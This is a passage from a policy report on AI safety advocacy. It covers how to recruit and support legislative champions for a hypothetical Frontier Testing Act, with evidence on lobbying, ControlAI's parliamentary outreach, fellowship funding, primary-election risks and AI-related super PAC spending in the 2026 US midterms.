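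Matt Schruers, who runs the computer industry's trade group, told the same panel that preemption was "not really an objective" in itself and that companies wanted a harmonised national approach. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress could provide one by matching the strongest protections that states had already passed. For incident reports, this would mean adopting New York's 72-hour deadline nationwide. States would then have less reason to pass their own rules, and a federal floor would give companies much of the consistency they want from preemption. Democrats would concede less under Butler's approach than under the July bill, but Republicans would have to accept the strictest state rules as the national standard.

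## How do advocates recruit and support a champion?

Amy Klobuchar and Lori Trahan already wanted a frontier AI law when they began negotiating one, but many of their colleagues have no settled view on the subject and little time to form one. Advocates who want more champions have to find members whose existing interests connect to AI safety, then do enough of the work that those members have time to take up the issue.

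### Choosing whom to help

Suppose the lawyer who drafted the Frontier Testing Act's testing clauses is looking for a Republican senator to champion it. Senator Tennant has not yet heard of the Act and has never spoken about AI, but he sits on the Armed Services Committee and has complained for years that China steals American weapon designs. His seat gives him a say in the annual defence bill, and other conservatives trust him on security.

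The Act is closer to his interests than it looks. A developer's most valuable secret is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, and suggests Congress could make companies prevent such theft before training more powerful models. Under the Act, a company would have to report a serious theft, and its auditor could check how well it guarded its models.

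The lawyer also considers a Republican leader who influences more votes than Tennant but thinks any rule would help China. Converting him would be worth more, but trying would probably waste her time. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) starts from the puzzle that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If lobbying worked mainly by persuasion, they should focus on undecided legislators. Vote-buying doesn't explain the pattern well either. In one study the paper cites, farm groups raised their campaign contributions by only $180 during the debate on a major farm bill, which would be a very low price for a vote.

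Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbying is mostly a subsidy. A legislator cares about many issues but has too few staff to pursue them all. When a lobbyist gives a sympathetic office research, draft text and news of what other members think, the office can do more of what it already wanted to do. The lobbyist doesn't have to change the legislator's mind or strike a bargain that either side could break.

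The subsidy produces more work on AI in some legislators' offices than in others. Suppose Representative Brandt's office spends 40 of every 100 staff hours on AI, while a less interested colleague's office spends 10. A lobbyist saves each office ten hours by writing a speech on AI that the legislator already planned to give. If the offices divide the saved time as they divide the rest, Brandt's does four more hours of work on AI and her colleague's does one. Lobbyists can get more work on AI by offering help that an office must work to use. For example, before Brandt can use a draft amendment, her aide has to check it and find supporters, which takes time away from something else.

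This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to convert opponents. A group can't take staff away from a hostile senator, and he has no use for its arguments. Hall and Deardorff think direct persuasion makes sense only when a legislator's preference is weak, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt, a combination they consider uncommon. A cloture vote on the Frontier Testing Act might qualify. Even then, the lawyer could do much of her persuading through Tennant, by telling him which senators were wavering and what worried them.

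Hall and Deardorff expect a successful letter-writing campaign by voters to make a bill's supporters in the legislature work harder and to win over some members near the middle. Firm opponents would still vote no, but they might put less effort into stopping the bill. That could help in the Senate, where one determined member can use up days of floor time.

Most of these claims are predictions, although they fit the evidence on whom lobbyists contact. In a paper on trade policy, Serlin and You (2026) note that the idea of lobbying as an exchange of favours fits poorly with research on how lobbyists work. The theory is harder to apply to AI safety, because a group working on a new issue has few strong allies to subsidise, and its early meetings are partly for finding them. An ally in this sense is someone who shares a particular aim, whatever their party, so Tennant could be an ally on stolen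 models but oppose the power to suspend models.

### Getting a meeting and using it

The lawyer emails Tennant's defence aide, gets no reply and emails again. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recommends following up like this. She briefs British parliamentarians for ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Cold approaches worked better than she expected, and nobody got angry when she followed up. She also ends each meeting by asking whether a colleague might be interested.

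A request from someone in the senator's own state may be more likely to succeed. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which a call from an interest group's employee did not increase state legislators' support for the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. The lawyer therefore asks the owner of a defence supplier in Tennant's state to request the meeting and come with her.

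An advocate has to decide whether to open with a story or with technical evidence. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested this choice on state legislators in late 2021. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices, sending each one of six messages chosen at random. The messages told a story, gave expert information or simply described the think tank, and they emphasised either technological competition or ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the researchers' summary, gives as examples a story about growing competition between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

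Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting the legislators who clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar. Compared with a plain description of the think tank, expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent and stories increased it by 34 per cent, so stories worked at least as well. Legislators responded equally to messages about ethics and competition, whatever their party. Those in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

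These are relative increases, so the absolute effects may be small. If 50 offices in 1,000 would have responded to the plain message, a 34 per cent increase would add only 17 offices. A click is also weak evidence that a legislator would support a bill. The experiment took place about a year before ChatGPT was released, when hardly any legislators had taken a public position on AI, so party might matter more now.

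Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, found that congressional committees cited scientific research more often when Democrats controlled them, and that left-leaning think tanks cited it more than right-leaning ones. This doesn't show that Republicans are indifferent to evidence, since they may rely more on other kinds, such as testimony from officers or business owners. The lawyer could begin with a case of stolen technology and leave the technical papers with Tennant's aide. With a Democrat who already followed the research, she might start with the papers instead.

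The choice of speaker may matter more than the material. Camp and colleagues ran four experiments in two state legislatures, in which lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators information about pending measures. None of the lobbyists measurably increased legislators' public support for the measures. But in three of the experiments, the lobbyists relied mostly on email and asked legislators to tweet their support, and in one of those nobody tweeted. Those three experiments are therefore weak evidence about what a good meeting can do.

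In the other, more informative experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues met legislators in person to explain bills on the subject, while a member of the legislature's staff gave the same information to others. The veteran had no detectable effect, but the staff member raised cosponsorship of the bills by about four percentage points. An earlier experiment in the same legislature had found a similar effect. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer explains that he had worked for a caucus in that legislature and briefed about 75 legislators on four bills each, which he picked at random from 16.

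Legislators apparently change their positions in response to information, but they are more cautious when the information comes from someone campaigning for a bill. Tennant's aide may therefore be the most important person at the meeting. If the aide understands the Act and thinks it is sound, Tennant can later hear about it from someone who works for him.

### A small first request

The lawyer asks Tennant to sign a letter to the Defense Secretary rather than sponsor the Act. The question in it is whether companies that sell AI to the military protect their models as carefully as they must protect weapon designs. Signing takes little time and fits his record. It also gives him a reason to learn more, because the department will reply and his aide will have to read the answer. Pat Nolan recruited conservatives to prison reform in much the same way, starting with a phone call or an endorsement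 and asking for more later.

A specific request also makes the problem seem more manageable. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls a parliamentarian who interrupted her explanation to ask for something practical, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now brings up possible next steps earlier.

She herself usually asks for a signature on a public statement. The statement notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. ControlAI showed the text to some MPs and their staff, who predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

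### What ControlAI's count can show

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began systematic briefings in late 2024. By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to staff alone. About 42 per cent were with members of the House of Commons, 35 per cent with members of the House of Lords, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. More than 100 parliamentarians had backed the statement. According to ControlAI, they included Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister.

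The first ten or so parliamentarians were the hardest to recruit, because signing seemed riskier when few others had signed. The number of supporters then grew steadily to 40 or 50, and faster after that as they introduced their colleagues. García Martínez says she noticed little difference between the parties, and a parliamentarian's background mattered more. She warns against changing the message to please one side, because people who compare what they were told will find out.

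lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post written with a co-author, puts the total at 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About three full-time staff worked on this. The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it recruited parliamentarians at one of the fastest rates, about 94 a year. But the writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, as they disclose, and the campaigns asked for very different commitments. Signing a statement about extinction takes more nerve than joining a group that supports environmental principles.

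Nobody knows how many of the 125 would have taken the same position without ControlAI. Parliamentarians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who ignore the invitation. García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI development also made her colleagues' work easier. The faster growth after 40 or 50 supporters fits her account of parliamentarians persuading one another, but growing public alarm could have produced the same pattern.

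Many of the signatures didn't come directly from meetings. According to lgonza, about 48.5 per cent of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after ControlAI met them. Even if all 160 meetings had been first meetings with such politicians, that rate would account for only about 78 supporters, leaving more than 40 who signed another way. lgonza attributes five to ten signatures to emails from the public. Some of the other signatories may have heard about the campaign from colleagues, in which case ControlAI deserves part of the credit, but others may have agreed with the statement all along.

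The post's best argument for ControlAI's influence is that its writers found no comparable group of legislators acknowledging extinction risk in other countries. The campaign therefore probably produced a good share of the public support, though British politicians may have been unusually receptive because Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023. A randomised test would be much more convincing. ControlAI could list 200 legislators it had never contacted, invite a random half to briefings, and compare how many in each half signed before it invited the others.

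Gathering signatures is also a long way from passing a law. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 lawmakers backed the campaign, led by Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords. Most have only signed, but Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has done much more. In March he and colleagues from three parties proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. He also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, bills of this kind very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

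If the other 124 signatures helped ControlAI find Sobel and made it safer for him to act, the campaign may have been worthwhile even if most signatories do nothing more. Advocates in Washington could use a similar statement to identify likely champions. ControlAI has already started meeting lawmakers there. With little more than one full-time employee, it met 18 members of Congress and staff from over 90 offices in about nine months. But members of Congress may see more risk in signing, since AI companies and investors spend heavily on American elections.

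### Drafts, a partner and the credit

Suppose the Defense Secretary's reply is vague and Tennant is annoyed. His aide asks the lawyer what Congress could do. She drafts two pages for the defence bill to require security audits of companies selling AI to the military, and sends them with a short explanation of each clause. She also offers Tennant an hour with a former intelligence officer who has investigated similar thefts. Tennant's office rewrites the text and drops one of the clauses. The lawyer accepts the changes because Tennant will find it easier to defend a measure his own staff have worked on.

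After the committee adopts the amendment, she shows the aide the Frontier Testing Act and points out that it would apply similar audits to every frontier developer. Tennant might refuse at this point, and she should let him. He is still useful if he supports only the defence amendment, and if she presses him into backing a bill he dislikes, he may withdraw when a donor complains.

If Tennant is interested, he needs a Democratic partner. Brandt is in the House, so the lawyer looks for a Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which would probably handle the Act. That senator could ask for a hearing while Tennant talks to conservatives. Before suggesting a joint text, the lawyer asks each of them separately what they could not accept. Tennant might want a short time limit on any suspension of a model, and the Democrat might refuse to override state laws. García Martínez recommends deciding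 early which parts of a policy are essential and which are not. For the Act, compulsory testing is essential, but the exact reporting deadline probably isn't.

Legislators can also help one another. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private group, "Frontier AI Legislators", in which Democratic state lawmakers share bill language and compare notes on industry lobbying. A Republican state legislator with a similar bill would have to get this help elsewhere. Advocates could set up a Republican equivalent, or a joint group if members trusted one another enough to discuss their opponents' tactics across party lines.

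When Tennant and his partner announce their support, the lawyer doesn't speak. Each senator needs something to show voters, and a Republican gains little by standing beside a Washington advocacy group. The liberal foundations that paid for conservative work on prisons didn't insist on credit. Some House members resented the Nunn–Lugar programme because it carried two senators' names. But giving away the credit makes it harder for a group to prove its value to donors. This may tempt groups to pursue what they can easily count, such as signatures, even when helping one senator with a difficult negotiation would achieve more.

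### Different reasons for the same request

Tennant's reasons won't appeal to everyone whose vote the Act needs. The letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations sent to the Senate in September shows how groups with different interests can support the same policy. The signatories included consumer advocates, social conservatives, Common Sense Media, which focuses on children, and the veterans' group Common Defense. Beyond their three shared conditions, they mentioned chatbot rules for children and whistleblower protections only as other measures worth considering, so no group had to give up its own priorities or adopt everyone else's.

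The table suggests how an advocate might connect several concerns to independent testing of frontier models.

| Concern | Reason to support testing | Possible messenger |
|---|---|---|
| National security | It could reveal that a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons | Retired officer |
| Children | Companies have released products that harmed young users | Parent |
| Work | It could show which jobs a model might soon do | Union leader |
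| Religion | People should stay in control of decisions about human life | Member of the clergy |
| Distrust of large companies | A company shouldn't be the only judge of its own product | Consumer advocate |

The Frontier Testing Act's connection to jobs is the weakest. Testing might warn employees about what was coming, but the Act would not stop employers from replacing them. A union that backed it to protect jobs would have good reason to feel misled. Advocates can emphasise different benefits to different people, but they should be able to repeat every argument in front of all of them.

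Outside validators can make these arguments to audiences that don't trust an AI safety group. García Martínez found that MPs took the subject more seriously when she handed them the names of the scientists and executives who had signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk. Some MPs objected that the executives were exaggerating AI's power to attract investment. She replied that independent scientists agreed with the executives, and that some employees had risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

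In October 2025, a politically broader group signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. The signatories included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Obama; Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist; Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

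Mullen would probably be the best of these for Tennant, whose main concern is security, while Bannon might do more to reassure populist voters. But they signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a different policy from testing today's models, so the lawyer would have to ask them about the Act before using their names. Quoting the October statement could also backfire with a senator who would accept audits but thinks a ban would let China win.

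Clergy may reach Republicans who pay little attention to scientists or generals. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical leaders who had advised Trump, wrote to him supporting useful AI tools but opposing autonomous machines that would be smarter than people and that nobody could control. They shared his enthusiasm for American leadership in AI, so he couldn't easily dismiss them as opponents of the technology. Their influence on him is less clear, since he still opposes binding rules. A pastor from Tennant's home state might have more effect on Tennant than either of them, especially if the pastor kept raising the subject after the first meeting.

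### Who pays for the help?

Drafts, experts and briefings cost money, and much of the money for AI safety work comes from a few wealthy donors. The sharpest criticism of this funding has been about fellowships that place outside experts in congressional offices and federal agencies. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress. Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also commissioned Soskis's study of Nunn–Lugar. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had invested in Anthropic.

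Critics told Politico that such fellows could draw Congress's attention away from existing harms, such as discrimination by automated systems, and towards speculative catastrophes. They also worried that licensing rules would protect leading companies from smaller rivals. Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and that its funders did not choose the fellows or where they worked. Congressional offices decide which fellows to accept and what work to give them, and scientific societies have run similar programmes since the 1970s. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also funding a group of AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

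These replies answer the charge that donors give fellows orders, but they don't fully answer Hall and Deardorff's argument that subsidies can distort representation without corrupting anyone. Suppose one senator wants to work on AI catastrophes and another on biased hiring software, and both are short of staff. If a donor pays for an expert on catastrophes and nobody pays for one on hiring software, Congress will do more about catastrophes, even if both senators behave honestly and the fellow never recommends a policy.

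The experiment with the veterans' bills strengthens the criticism. If legislators trust information from staff more than from lobbyists, a donor who pays for a staff member may gain more influence than one who hires a lobbyist. That trust is also a good reason to want knowledgeable staff. An office with no one who understands AI will get much of its information from AI companies, which have plenty of people to provide it. García Martínez quotes an estimate that Meta alone employed 65 federal lobbyists in 2024. In Britain, lgonza counts nearly nine industry voices for every voice from outside industry in AI meetings with ministers at the technology department.

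The imbalance is a fair reason to fund safety advocates, but that funding doesn't help people whose concerns neither the companies nor the safety donors share. Congress could address more of the problem by paying for its own experts. It had an Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when the new Republican majority stopped funding it. Until Congress creates something similar, fellowship programmes could publicly name their funders and the offices where their fellows work, and raise money from donors with different priorities.

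The lawyer should think about this before offering Tennant a fellow. Tennant's office could use the help, and a good fellow might understand the Act better than anyone else on his staff. But an opponent could tell Republican voters that a billionaire who gives mostly to Democrats was paying the senator's AI adviser. Tennant might do better to hire the same person on a Senate salary, even if that left another post empty.

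## What does a champion risk, and who can offset the risk?

Opponents could attack Senator Tennant for having an adviser paid for by a Democratic donor. If he defends the Frontier Testing Act, they could also back a rival in his next Republican primary. President Trump could attack him, donors could leave, and party leaders could keep his other bills off the Senate floor. Representative Brandt has less to fear from Trump, but the AI industry can spend money against Democrats too.

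### Fear of the primary

Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong, in *Rejecting Compromise* (2020), ask why legislators vote against "half-loaf" compromises, which give them only part of what they want but which they consider better than current law. A Republican who badly wants a single national standard for AI would face this choice over the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which includes one but also requires audits.

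Anderson and colleagues found that state legislators who thought voters were very likely to punish them for compromising were 21 per cent less likely to vote for a given compromise. The link was similar among local officials. Legislators feared primary voters more than donors or general-election voters. These are survey answers, so part of the link may run the other way. A legislator who dislikes a compromise may assume that voters will too.

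The fear is only partly justified. In a survey experiment, Anderson and colleagues found that most voters, including most primary voters, rewarded legislators who compromised. The exception was primary voters in the legislator's own party who opposed compromise on that issue. Even a small group of such voters can matter if they feel strongly. Suppose 1,000 people vote in Tennant's primary. If 800 of them like the Act but only 3 per cent of those switch to him because of it, he gains 24 votes. If 30 per cent of the other 200 abandon him, he loses 60.

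In UC Santa Barbara's *A Recipe for Gridlock*, Anderson suggests that negotiating in private could protect legislators from the threat of a primary challenge while they work out a deal, though the talks wouldn't stay hidden. Privacy would give Tennant time to win concessions he could show to conservatives, but he would still have to vote in public.

### What Bob Inglis's defeat can show

Bob Inglis's defeat is the best-known warning about such primaries. He represented a very conservative district in South Carolina, and in 2009 he introduced a bill to tax carbon and use the money to cut payroll taxes. The next year he won only about 29 per cent of the vote in a primary runoff against Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor.

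Inglis offended voters on more than the carbon tax. He had also voted for the 2008 bank rescue, opposed sending more troops to Iraq, and voted to reprimand Joe Wilson, a fellow South Carolina Republican who had shouted "You lie!" at President Obama. He told constituents to turn off Glenn Beck's television programme. Because he had taken all these positions and faced voters at the height of the Tea Party movement, nobody can say how many votes he lost because of the carbon tax.

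Jeff Flake, an Arizona Republican, is a rough comparison to Inglis. He cosponsored Inglis's carbon tax bill and voted to reprimand Wilson, but he had opposed the bank rescue and was known for attacking government spending. He kept his House seat in 2010 and won a Senate seat two years later. Of the eight House Republicans who voted for the 2009 climate bill, seven ran for Congress in 2010, and only Mike Castle lost a primary. But most of the eight represented less conservative places than Inglis did, and Mark Kirk of Illinois had by then promised to oppose such a bill in the Senate.

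Flake's survival suggests that conservatives forgive one unorthodox position more readily than several, as they did with Charles Colson. Tennant would be safer if he kept his usual positions on taxes and immigration while defending the Act. An advocate shouldn't ask him to sign unrelated bills to please his Democratic partner.

### How the White House stopped a Republican's bill in Utah

Doug Fiefia's bill on AI safety plans failed, and voters did not punish him for it. The bill, HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, also covered risks to children and included civil penalties and whistleblower protections. *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, his announcement in Utah Policy, claims that 90 per cent of Utah voters supported the bill.

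White House officials spoke with Fiefia several times over a few weeks and urged him to drop the bill, telling him that no change would make it acceptable, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. On 12 February 2026, they bypassed him and wrote to the state Senate's majority leader, Kirk Cullimore Jr., as Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) revealed. Their one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda.

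Fiefia told NPR that he received no explanation (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). Michael McKell, the Republican sponsoring the bill in the Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns but didn't say what they were (KUER, 2026). A sponsor can't negotiate over an objection that nobody will describe, so an extended deadline like the one Tennant won for his colleagues would not have helped here.

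Days after the memo, Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader in the House, moved to "circle" the bill, a Utah term for setting it aside, and it never received a final vote (Utah Public Radio, 2026). Broadband Breakfast later reported that the bill died in the Senate, but it appears never to have left the House. The bill had cleared its House committee unanimously, so the timing makes the White House the most likely cause, though Snider may have had other reasons.

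Other Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes advanced in the same session, according to News From The States. The administration seems to have objected mainly to the duties AI safety advocates most want, those on companies building frontier models.

Fiefia had defenders. Parents campaigning for online safety wrote to the governor and legislative leaders, and on 3 March more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure, as Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) describes. The legislators pointed out that his executive order exempted child safety laws, but their letter came more than two weeks after the memo, too late to help. If Fiefia had gathered the signatures in January, Snider might have found it harder to set the bill aside, because pleasing the White House would have meant disappointing fellow Republicans. Fiefia will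 have those names when he reintroduces the bill.

### Who is paying for and against AI rules?

Rival groups spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light federal rules that override state laws. It supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), it had received $75.5 million through March 2026, nearly all of it from three sources. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. The network said it had raised more than $125 million in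 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million for that year. Pledges and gifts to its nonprofit arm, which can keep donors' names secret, may account for the difference.

Brad Carson, the Democrat who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Its nonprofit parent, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised $80 million. Anthropic had given $20 million of this (Axios, 2026, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). By September, The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* put Anthropic's donations at $40 million, so the company had probably given again.

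Tomorrow Together, a Democratic organisation, spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation of AI and data centres, according to Riccardi in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*.

The table gives each group's spending on candidates and its record. The party figures come from federal filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and in Transformer's pages on Public First's Democratic arm and its Republican arm, *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and, for Tomorrow Together, from the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*.

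| Group | For Democrats | For Republicans | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $10.3 million | $18.8 million | 41 of 48 candidates won |
| Public First | $18.5 million | $7.9 million | 10 of 17 candidates won |
| Tomorrow Together | $6.5 million | None known | Won all 6 races |

Leading the Future also spent $8.2 million against Democrats, nearly all of it against one candidate. Both large networks spent more than the table shows, because the filings in it leave out other costs, such as issue advertisements and transfers to other committees. Public First says it put over $63 million into the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million.

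Leading the Future reported spending nothing against any Republican. The table omits that figure, though it may be the most useful one for a Republican deciding whether to support AI rules. The network can still hurt a Republican by helping a rival. It spent $877,000 on advertising for Aaron Flint in a Republican primary for a Montana House seat, and his opponent, Al Olszewski, lost by 30 points. "I got crushed," Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times in *'I got crushed'* (2026). But Trump had endorsed Flint, as Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported, and that could easily matter more than the advertisements.

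Public First's Republican arm exists to offset this kind of spending, but it had less than half as much to spend on Republicans as Leading the Future did. It supported Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Lau and colleagues report that in November she joined two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, in releasing an outline of another AI proposal. Maloy had worked for Stewart and succeeded him in Congress, so the group was probably helping an existing ally, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying would predict.

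One advertisement for Maloy before her June primary made an ordinary appeal to party loyalty, quoting Trump saying that she "will never let you down". A similar appeal may be the best protection for Tennant too, since it would remind conservatives that he is one of them without starting an argument about AI. But a victory won this way would give him no mandate for the Act.

The money carries its own risk. About 94 per cent of what the Republican arm had raised by the end of September came from Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues that this defeats the disclosure rules for super PACs. If Tennant accepted this help, a rival could call him the candidate of Anthropic and anonymous billionaires, and he would struggle to disprove it.

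### What the results can't prove

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of the time and Public First's won 59 per cent, but many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in seats they were almost certain to win, so the gap doesn't show that it spent its money better. If, for example, 40 of its 48 candidates had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the other eight had a 40 per cent chance, they would be expected to win about 41 races without any advertising, which is the number they actually won.

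Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which relays a WIRED report. They included Flint, who had easily beaten Olszewski in the primary, and Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. The network spent $5.2 million on Graham in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Several of Public First's Republicans also lost, while its Democrats did better, UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports. The swing to the Democrats is a simpler explanation for both patterns than anything the groups did.

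Tomorrow Together's six wins call for the same caution, because it is a Democratic group that backed candidates in a very good year for Democrats. If each candidate already had an 85 per cent chance of winning, all six would win about 38 per cent of the time even if the group changed no results. If each had a 50 per cent chance, all six would win less than 2 per cent of the time, so six wins would be much stronger evidence that the group made a difference. Anyone judging the claim would need to know what the polls showed before the group spent its money.

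The large networks focused on primaries, spending $50.7 million there and only 5 per cent of their direct spending on contested general elections, according to an Intercept analysis described in HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Money is more likely to change the result of a primary, because voters can't choose by party and often know little about the candidates. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, narrowly won her primary after a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million supporting her. The race was close enough that this spending could have decided it, but so could many other factors.

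### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive of these fights was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the state's RAISE Act. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025 and spent about $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member.

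NDTV Profit calls Bores's defeat possibly Leading the Future's highest-profile achievement, and other lawmakers may have drawn the same conclusion. But Bores had more money on his side than against him, so spending alone can't explain why he lost. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" when the campaign against him began, and thought that becoming the industry's first enemy had given him a boost. The attacks may have cost him the nomination, or they may have turned a minor candidate into a serious one who still lost.

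Winning the race cost Leading the Future support from two donors. OpenAI employees protested afterward, and Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor it had named, said in October that he wouldn't give again. Public First's candidates also included Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had each led the writing of another state AI law. Both won seats in Congress in November. A state legislator who compared what happened to all three candidates would have little reason to think that writing an AI law ends a political career.

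Campaign money can also deter lawmakers without defeating anyone. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, thinks Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety". Election results can't show that effect, because a senator who decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no record. Still, the group's spending hasn't reliably won agreement. It spent more than $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails.

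### What did the 56 per cent mean?

In an NBC News exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres either crucial to their vote for Congress (23 per cent) or a major factor in it (33 per cent). Advocates could use this figure to reassure a nervous Republican, but it is much weaker evidence than it seems.

The Center for AI Safety notes that voters could call several issues crucial, and that more of them chose corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement than AI. Calling an issue crucial also doesn't show which way it pushed a voter. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth largest cause of the backlash. That seems reasonable, but he wants stronger AI rules, which gives him and others who want them a reason to find AI in the result.

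The question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for reasons unrelated to dangerous models. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65 per cent opposed building data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked opponents why, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent the quality of local life, and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A senator could satisfy most of these opponents by opposing a building permit, without supporting frontier model testing.

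The same survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. That is the best evidence that the issue affected votes, but people who had already turned against Trump may have turned against data centres because he promoted them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* adds that most Republicans disagreed with their party's position and opposed a data centre in their area, but still voted mainly for Republicans.

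### Finding the next Republican champion

Republicans have good reason to reconsider their closeness to the industry. Jon Husted lost his Senate seat in Ohio after the party's campaign committee warned that data centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where the party needed it (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Weeks earlier, senators Joni Ernst of Iowa and Rick Scott of Florida had responded to Josh Hawley's plan for AI liability by stressing competition with China (MeriTalk).

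Changing sides late didn't help two Texas Republicans much. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the governor, Greg Abbott, and the attorney general, Ken Paxton, both turned against data centres as the backlash grew, and both lost. Abbott's opponent called his pause on permits a pause "in name only". The two might have lost anyway, since Democrats won every statewide race in Texas that year, but their experience suggests that a Republican should take a position on AI well before voters demand one.

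The losses also changed which Republicans are left to recruit. Those who lost tended to represent places that Democrats could win, where supporting popular AI rules might have helped them. Many who remain hold safer seats and have more to fear from a primary than from a Democrat. For such a senator, evidence about Republican primary voters in the state would be more useful than evidence that voters nationally want AI rules, as would a promise of help if a challenger appeared.

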